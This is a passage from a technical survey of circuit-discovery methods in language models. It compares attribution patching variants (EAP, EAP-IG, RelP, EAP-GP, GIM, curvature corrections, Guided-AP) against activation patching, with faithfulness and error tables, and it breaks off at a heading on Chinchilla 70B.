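In Hanna and colleagues' version of indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.25 would have a faithfulness of $(3.25-0.03)/(3.80-0.03)$, or 85 percent. Faithfulness exceeds 100 percent if the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference.

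### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, because a gradient taken only in the clean run can be zero even if the edge matters. EAP-IG averages the gradient over $m$ inputs that blend the two prompts' embeddings:

$$\hat\Delta^{\text{IG}}_{u\to v} = \big(o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{h_v} M\Big(e_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})\Big).$$

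Setting $m=1$ gives EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $m=5$, which takes about five times as much computation, and found that three steps would have been enough. Using more than one step also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

An edge's score may not equal its patching effect, even with infinitely many steps, as with integrated gradients for components that move together. In EAP-IG, also, only the embeddings move in a straight line, while the activations inside the model usually follow curved paths.

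Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's estimates correlated more strongly with the exact effects on every task, always above 0.8, but its errors were not consistently smaller. EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges.

EAP-IG's circuits were often more faithful than EAP's. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges and had to be pruned, which removed its 100- and 200-edge circuits entirely. For naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size.

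On indirect object identification, circuits built from exact edge effects soon passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6. When the model had to name the category of an object, however, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and neither set of exact scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may perform well because it omits important heads that hurt performance.

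### Why overlap and faithfulness disagree

On indirect object identification, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the nodes in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0 percent. On Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51 percent.

Overlap counts all nodes or edges equally, but a circuit may depend entirely on one of them. If ten edges form a chain from the embedding to the logits, a circuit with nine of them has 90 percent overlap but carries no information along the chain. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP is especially important because many later components depend on that MLP's output. Conversely, if a model has two routes that can back each other up, two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful.

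Comparisons between tasks show the same problem. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared nodes divided by the number in either circuit. The circuits for naming categories and naming countries had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. No single overlap score can predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but mainly because faithfulness is easy to predict when overlap is very high or very low. At moderate overlap, researchers have to measure faithfulness directly.

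### Relevance patching

Three methods from 2025 change the gradient itself. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the activation difference but multiplies it by a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes a score backwards through a network while trying to keep its total constant:

$$\hat\Delta^{\text{RelP}}_c = \big(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \rho.$$

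In practice, RelP holds some quantities constant in the backward pass, including the normalisation scale. Many models' neurons use GELU, a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$ that equals $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ constant, so the coefficient is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the curve, rather than the gradient, which is the slope of the curve at that point.

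At $x=-0.75$, GELU is near the bottom of a shallow dip, so its gradient is only 0.001, while $\Phi(x)$ is 0.227. If patching changes $x$ to 0.75, the neuron's output rises by 0.75. The gradient gives an estimate of about 0.001, and RelP gives 0.34. RelP's estimate is less than half the true change, but it is large enough that the neuron doesn't look irrelevant. RelP would be exact for this neuron if patching changed $x$ to 0.

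Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on heads and layers rather than edges, using the indirect object task. Each cell below shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Attention outputs | Residual stream | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.006 → 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 | 0.501 → 0.948 |
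| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.910 → 0.952 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.717 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three kinds of activation. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so the large gain for attention outputs in GPT-2 Large must come from how RelP treats normalisation and MLPs. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

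RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. In a test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses RelP instead of integrated gradients to score both nodes and edges.

### EAP-GP and saturation

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) address a weakness they found in EAP-IG. For one edge in the indirect object task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, so those parts contributed almost nothing to the score.

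EAP-GP chooses a path that depends on the model. It starts at the clean activation $\gamma_0$ and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output $G$ closer to its output with the corrupted activation:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a_{\text{corr}})\big\rVert^2.$$

It then averages the gradients of the metric along this path and multiplies by the original activation difference. With 97.5 percent of GPT-2 Small's edges removed, the results on two tasks were:

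| Method | Indirect object | Time | Greater-Than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The percentages are faithfulness scores. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, and on Greater-Than there was little left to gain.

These results do not show that EAP-GP estimates patching effects more accurately. Flat stretches of the path can be needed for an accurate estimate. In the earlier example with $M(a) = a - \max(0, a-1)$, half the path was flat, and the average was exact only because it included that half. A path that avoids flat stretches will tend to overstate the effect. EAP-GP also multiplies gradients from a curved path by a straight-line difference, so its scores may not add up to the true change in the metric. The method may be better at detecting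 whether an edge matters than at measuring the size of its effect.

### GIM and redundant attention

The gradients of the redundant attention scores described earlier vanish because the scores can substitute for one another. Edin and colleagues designed GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) to estimate the effect of changing several such scores together.

The method computes the softmax normally in the forward pass but recomputes it at a higher temperature $T$ in the backward pass, which divides the scores by $T$ and makes the weights more even. Suppose the weights are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, and the metric's gradients with respect to them are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first score is $0.499 \times 0.002$, or about 0.001. At $T=2$ the weights become 0.485, 0.485 and 0.031, and the same product is 0.015. The gradient is larger because the third position, whose gradient differs from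 the other two, now has more weight.

GIM also holds the normalisation scale constant and corrects for double counting in products. Suppose a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$. At $x=3$ their product is 180, so setting $x$ to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient estimate is a fall of 360, because it includes the full 180 once through the query and once through the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient at such products, and RelP applies the same correction to the gates in some models' MLPs.

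Since GIM aims to estimate joint effects, its scores may be inaccurate for the effect of patching a single head.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These methods are hard to compare if each paper chooses its own tasks and circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and combines the results into two scores:

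$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - F(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and increases when circuits perform better or worse than the full model. For CMD, edges are ranked by absolute score so that harmful edges can stay in.

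Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on this benchmark. It used nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent, and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. These are some of the CPR scores on hidden test data:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
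|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Selection of stable edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Exact edge patching did worse than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks. It measures each edge's effect correctly, but edges that have large effects individually may not work well together as a circuit.

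Scoring components did little better than a random ranking, which scores between 0.25 and 0.32. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a small circuit has room for only a few components. However, scoring components beat scoring edges for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions about colours, where integrated gradients on components reached 1.87 and EAP-IG, which scores edges, reached 1.05.

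EAP-IG clearly beat EAP on indirect object identification in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.02 compared with 0.15 (lower is better). It did slightly worse than EAP on the hardest science questions in Llama 3.1, with 0.22 compared with 0.18. The choice of replacement value often mattered more than the choice between these two methods. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, EAP scored 0.03 with activations from a matched prompt and 0.29 with mean activations. The benchmark's test uses matched prompts, which favours methods that score edges in the same way.

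The hybrid ensemble that Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* had the strongest CPR scores in the competition. It averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. Nikankin and colleagues' method, which selects stable edges, did especially well on CMD. Its one conspicuous failure was on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

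Edin and colleagues have since reported state-of-the-art results for GIM, which they compared with methods including EAP-IG and the hybrid ensemble. They used the benchmark's public test set, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### How much the circuits vary

A circuit found on one set of prompts may not reappear on another. Zhang and Wang cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits can change when the prompts or the method's settings change. Nikankin and colleagues found that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some samples from a task and negative on others. They recompute the scores on many random resamples of the data and discard edges whose scores have inconsistent signs.

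Some variation may reflect real differences in how the model handles different inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and scored the edges of Gemma 2 2B separately for each group. The groups formed about five clusters with similar edge rankings. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different cluster from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between these two kinds of problem, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that the difference in rankings is not just noise.

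The scoring method can matter more than the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models, building each example's circuit from the highest-scoring 10 percent of components. Within each method, circuits for the same task were fairly consistent. Components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4 percent under RelP. For individual neurons, the figures were only 3.9 and 4.5 percent.

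Agreement between methods was much weaker. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of 0.23, so two circuits of equal size would share about 37 percent of their components. By comparison, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. MLPs made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Since both methods used the same model and task, their disagreement must come from how they score components.

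## Predicting and correcting the errors of attribution patching

A gradient score doesn't indicate how wrong it may be. Kramár and colleagues' statistical test puts an upper bound on the size of the effects that a search may have missed, but it doesn't identify which individual estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang try to identify them by calculating how much the metric curves as an activation changes. Later, with a third colleague, they patched a small sample of components and used the errors in the estimates for those components to correct the other estimates.

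### The error as a curvature term

Let $a$ be a component's clean activation and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. On the straight line between the two activations, the metric is a function of one number, $h(t) = M(a + t\delta)$. Activation patching measures $h(1) - h(0)$, while attribution patching uses only the initial slope, $h'(0) = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta$. By Taylor's theorem, the difference between them is

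$$E = \Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi, \qquad \Phi = \int_0^1 (1-t)\big(h''(t) - h''(0)\big)\,dt,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation.

The curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ measures how fast the slope changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. The remainder $\Phi$ is zero if the curvature is constant along the whole path. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|h''(t) - h''(0)| \le L\,t\,|\delta|^3$, and integrating gives $|\Phi| \le L|\delta|^3/6$. Doubling the activation change therefore quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

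Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from three points on each path. With that estimate, the limit held for 82 percent of cases in GPT-2 Small and 95 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The failures in GPT-2 occurred mostly in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest.

For a full residual stream of 768 dimensions, $H$ has about 590,000 entries, but we don't need to compute them to get the curvature term. Backpropagation gives the gradient, and its dot product with $\delta$ is a single number. A second backward pass, through the calculation of that number, gives the vector $H\delta$, known as a Hessian–vector product. The dot product of this vector with $\delta$ gives the curvature term.

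### A reliability score and two corrections

The reliability score is the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score of 0.1 suggests the estimate is off by about 10 percent. At a score of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. Zhang and Wang recommend distrusting the estimate when the score exceeds a threshold set between 0.1 and 0.3. If the estimate is exactly zero, they treat the score as infinite.

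The one-step correction adds the curvature term to the estimate, giving $\hat\Delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ and leaving only the remainder as error. The multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal steps and takes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\Big], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

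Each step has a remainder of at most $L|\delta/K|^3/6$, and there are $K$ of them, so the limit on the total shrinks as $1/K^2$.

In the earlier toy component, with $M(a) = a - \max(0, a-1)$, $a$ moves from 2 to 0. The slope and curvature are both zero at the clean point, so one step still gives 0. The score is infinite and correctly flags this estimate, but the curvature provides no correction. Five steps start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each step changes $a$ by −0.4, so the total is −0.8, against a true change of −1. All of the improvement comes from the extra gradients, since the curvature is zero at all five points.

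The saturated attention head from the Pythia discussion has a smooth curve. Its attention is worth 3 units of the metric, and patching moves the difference between its two attention scores from 8 to −2. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, where the difference moves from 2 to −8.

| Estimate | Toy component | Head, 8 → −2 | Head, 2 → −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | −0.01 | −3.15 |
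| One-step correction | 0 | −0.06 | −15.14 |
| Five-step correction | −0.8 | −2.85 | −2.76 |
| Activation patching | −1 | −2.64 | −2.64 |

Both heads get high reliability scores, 5.0 and 3.8, a sign that the plain estimate may be wrong. This warning is right for the head that starts saturated, though the one-step correction barely changes its estimate. For the other head, the warning is mostly a false alarm, because the plain estimate is only 19 percent too large. The one-step correction makes that estimate worse, because the curve bends sharply at the start and then flattens, while the formula extends the initial bend over the whole distance. Using five steps works well for both heads.

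### Results on fourteen tasks

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They swapped names in the indirect object identification prompts and replaced one early token with a random one in the factual and Greater-Than prompts. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, using ten points.

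| Task and model | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect object** | | | | | |
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| **Factual** | | | | | |
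| Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |
| **Greater-Than** | | | | | |
| GPT-2 Small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
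| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |

The correction works best on indirect object identification. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 19.8 to 3.5 percent. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for one curvature term to correct, as with the second head in the worked example.

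Errors on the factual tasks stayed between 32 and 64 percent even after five steps, and more steps would probably not help much. Integrated gradients for a single head and the multi-step correction both converge to the patching effect. On the three factual tasks where both ran, they agreed to within half a percentage point. Two different approximations of the same integral would be unlikely to agree so closely unless both were near its value or both had missed the same abrupt change. If both were near its value, the remaining gap has some other cause, such as a difference in how the estimates and the patching effects were calculated.

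The error on the indirect object task has a similar floor in Pythia-410M. Going from one step to five lowered the theoretical limit on the error 25-fold, but the measured error fell only from 47.5 to 18.0 percent, close to the 17.3 percent error of integrated gradients.

### Head 4.11

For head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, activation patching measured an effect of 0.765 on the indirect object task, but attribution patching estimated only 0.174. The head ranks 7th by activation patching and 27th by the estimate. Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous token head, although Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head.

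The curvature term added 0.230, which raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. The reliability score was therefore $0.230/0.174 = 1.32$, well above the threshold. The corrected estimate is still about half the true effect, but the head now ranks high enough for a researcher to find and patch it.

| Heads kept | Overlap with patching, plain estimate | Overlap, corrected |
|---|---|---|
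| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

At three of the four cut-offs, the improvement amounts to one head, 4.11. Zhang and Wang also credit this head with the improvement in the top ten, but that cannot be right, because it still ranks 12th after the correction. The rest of the ranking hardly changed, and its rank correlation with patching went from 0.568 to 0.567.

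Corrected edge scores also produced better circuits in most tests. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the multi-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's metrics in five of six settings. The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG's circuit performance ratio was 3.29 and the multi-step version's was 2.15.

### How well the score detects errors

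On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used the score to detect estimates that were wrong by more than 50 percent. The area under the detection curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40 percent of all components (about 1,440), and only 36 percent of those (about 520) had bad estimates.

When Zhang and Wang divide the components into quarters by the size of the activation change or of the true effect, the area exceeds 0.97 for every model in the upper three quarters. A researcher can sort components by activation change before patching anything, but sorting by true effect requires the patching that the score is meant to avoid. The gap between 0.70 and 0.97 also suggests that the score is poor in the lowest quarter or that its scale differs between quarters. Either problem would make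 a single threshold for all components unreliable.

Zhang and Wang propose to score every component and then correct only those above the threshold. On GPT-2 Small this kept 97 percent of the gain with 28 percent of the computation, but that figure leaves out the computation needed for the scores. The numerator of the score is the curvature term, so anyone who has the score already has the one-step correction and might as well add it. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly or correct with several steps.

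### Corrections that take longer than patching

With equal computation, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. Zhang and Wang also report that on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, the correction beat integrated gradients with 3.5 times less computation. That comparison used integrated gradients at 35 points, which had an error of 18.5 percent. At ten points, integrated gradients had a lower error than at 35, and a slightly lower error than the correction.

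Ordinary activation patching is harder to beat. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible on Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of its 1,024 heads would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching all the heads takes 1,024 forward passes and measures each head's effect exactly. A one-step correction for a single head takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching that head takes only one forward pass.

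Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in a later paper, which Wang also co-authored. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian–vector product took as long as about 15 patches, partly because they could run 16 patches at once. They also included the corrections in the comparison on Gemma 2 9B neurons described earlier. The table shows total error on the indirect object task, measured in the same way.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
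|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patch the top 256 | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Correct 256 with one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Correct 256 with five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Patch every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five steps thus took longer than patching all 14,336 in the layer.

A single Hessian–vector product can cover every component at once, and Zhang and Wang describe this as the reason their method scales. But the result for component $i$ is then

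$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with all the other components. The correction for patching $i$ alone is $\tfrac12\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$. Take the earlier metric $qk$, with both signals at 0 before patching and 1 after. Patching $q$ alone has no effect, and the separate correction is also 0. The joint calculation adds one half to $q$ and one half to $k$.

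These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that for the median head among all 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of its interactions with other heads was 77 times its own curvature. Among 32 heads, the ratio was 5.8. The joint calculation, though fast, may therefore be far from a single component's correction. Separate calculations take longer than patching.

### Where the curvature comes from

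Zhang and Wang also argue that the error comes mainly from how later layers respond, and that earlier fixes such as AtP\* and GIM fall short because they address only a local nonlinearity. As evidence, they studied MLP neurons, which receive an input $z$ and output $f(z)$, and compared the metric's second derivative with $f''(z)$. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ produced errors above 750 percent.

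By the chain rule, however, the second derivative is

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''\,f'(z)^2 + M'\,f''(z),$$

where $M'$ and $M''$ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature enters multiplied by $M'$, the slope of everything after it. A formula that leaves out $M'$ will fail even if the neuron's own nonlinearity causes all of the error.

A better test is to patch the same neurons before and after the activation function. The true effect and the later layers are the same in both cases. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 percent before the activation function and 6.2 percent after it. Most of the error for these neurons therefore comes from their own activation function. For attention heads, only later layers can introduce an error, because a head's output comes after its softmax.

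### AtP\* and GIM on individual heads

Zhang and Wang leave AtP\* out of the table of fourteen tasks, saying it works at a different granularity. They include it in a smaller comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, where the median error for heads was 4.4 percent for the plain estimate, 2.9 for AtP\*, 2.6 for GIM and 1.0 for the one-step correction. This may not be a fair test of AtP\*. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's activation region changes, whereas in the method of Kramár and colleagues it blocks one layer at a time. Zhang and Wang also list AtP\* as needing no more computation than attribution patching, although GradDrop needs extra backward passes.

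GIM did well in this comparison but not in the larger one, where it was significantly worse than the plain estimate on 12 of 13 tasks and better only on Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the plain estimate's top five heads overlapped with patching's top five by 46 percent, and GIM's by 24 percent. This is consistent with GIM being designed to estimate joint effects.

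### Learning the errors from a few patches

Every exact patch reveals the error of one estimate. If other components have similar errors, that measurement can help to correct them too. This is the idea of Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced. On a single prompt, with 256 patches to spend on a layer, it works as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
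2. Patch 64 neurons, drawn at random in equal numbers from the groups, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Use the exact values for all 256, and add the median of the 64 errors to every other estimate.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.92, their median would be 0.02 but their mean would be 0.20, and adding the mean would make most estimates worse.

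The next table gives the reduction in average error compared with spending the same running time on patching the largest estimates.

| Model | Indirect object | Factual | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of the nine settings and almost doubled on the indirect object task in Gemma. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from the thousands with small ones.

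Numerical precision also affects the measured reduction. Recalculating the reference effects on the same task with a more precise final step lowered the reduction from 17.4 to 10.1 percent. Using the extra precision for the patches behind the correction as well brought it back to 16.3 percent. Some of the original shift was therefore probably rounding error.

These gains do little to help find important components. Guided-AP and ordinary verification both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding one number to all the unpatched estimates leaves their order unchanged, so a neuron with a badly underestimated positive effect still ranks below the same neurons. The method is more useful when someone needs accurate values for thousands of small effects, for instance to add them up.

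Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. For an average error of 1 percent on the indirect object task in Gemma, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while ordinary verification needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, ordinary verification needed only 32 patches and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2 percent.

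### Errors that recur across prompts

Guided-AP can also use errors from earlier prompts, because a component's error tends to recur within a task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three tasks in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task and model, they made 1,600 patches on 50 calibration prompts, then used the measured errors to correct heads' average estimates over 100 new prompts without patching those prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 percent in Qwen3-8B and 79 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Only 13 to 18 percent of the heads had calibration patches, and the rest kept their original estimates.

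On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52 percent. Subtracting a correction $c$ from a head's true average error $e$ reduces the size of the error only if $c$ has the same sign as $e$ and $|c| < 2|e|$. For calibration, the procedure patched heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest. A head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on a typical one, so the correction can have the wrong sign or be too large. The results did not establish an improvement on subject–verb agreement.

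Past errors can also guide the choice of which heads to patch on a new prompt. Choosing heads requires only the typical size of each head's error, while correcting an estimate also requires the error's sign. For example, if a head's estimate is too high by 1 on half the prompts and too low by 1 on the other half, its average error is 0 and provides no correction, but the head is still worth patching on every prompt.

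With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing heads by their past errors reduced the error on the indirect object task by 12 percent in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by 20 and 18 percent in the two models. A variant that predicts the size of errors from curvature, with 128 patches per prompt, reduced the error on factual completion by 31 and 35 percent. Curvature may therefore be more useful for deciding where to patch than for replacing the patches.

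Calibration also has to be used on many prompts before it saves time overall. Zhang and colleagues project that corrected averages, where they help at all, reach that point after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Choosing heads by past errors takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. Many interpretability experiments use 50 to 200 prompts, and at that scale the time is better spent on more patches.

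### Two robot-control models

An estimate that works in one model may fail in another. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a first-order estimate of the effect of swapping weights between two versions of a model. The estimate identified 80 percent of the true top 1,000 neurons in a model with 3 billion parameters, but only 49 percent in one with 13 billion. The difference is larger between two models that control robots.

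*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers altered the instruction by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects absent from the scene, or removing the text entirely. They then restored the clean output of one attention layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements. Their metric was the model's training loss, which measures how far its prediction is from a recorded demonstration.

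The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the patching effects in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were 0.972 and 0.097, so in π0.5 the estimates were not even useful for deciding which layers to patch first.

Reversed directions caused the worst errors. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, patching in the clean activation lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.35. The estimates were increases of 0.0002 to 0.0013, so they had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251 and the ordinary correlation to 0.097, so this one kind of change does not explain the failure.

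Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear approximation breaks down in early layers because more nonlinear steps follow them. That fits the largest errors in π0.5, but GR00T's early layers also have many layers after them. The models also receive the instruction differently, since π0.5's movement generator shares its attention layers with the language model, while GR00T's has separate layers for reading the language model's output. The models differ in other ways too, so the experiment cannot show that this difference is the cause. The researchers ran each model at its released numerical precision, and rounding may have affected estimates as small as 0.0002.

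The failure weakens some of the study's findings about π0.5. For example, the finding that π0.5 is more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns comes from the gradient estimates. The opposite finding about GR00T also comes from gradient estimates, but patching a selection of GR00T's layers showed that those estimates were accurate.

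## Output projections and self-repair

Direct logit attribution measures how far a component's output points towards the answer and, unlike a gradient, ignores what later layers do with that output. An early circuit study of a large language model found some components that wrote strongly towards the answer but could be removed with little effect on performance, and others that wrote almost nothing towards the answer but were indispensable.

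### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

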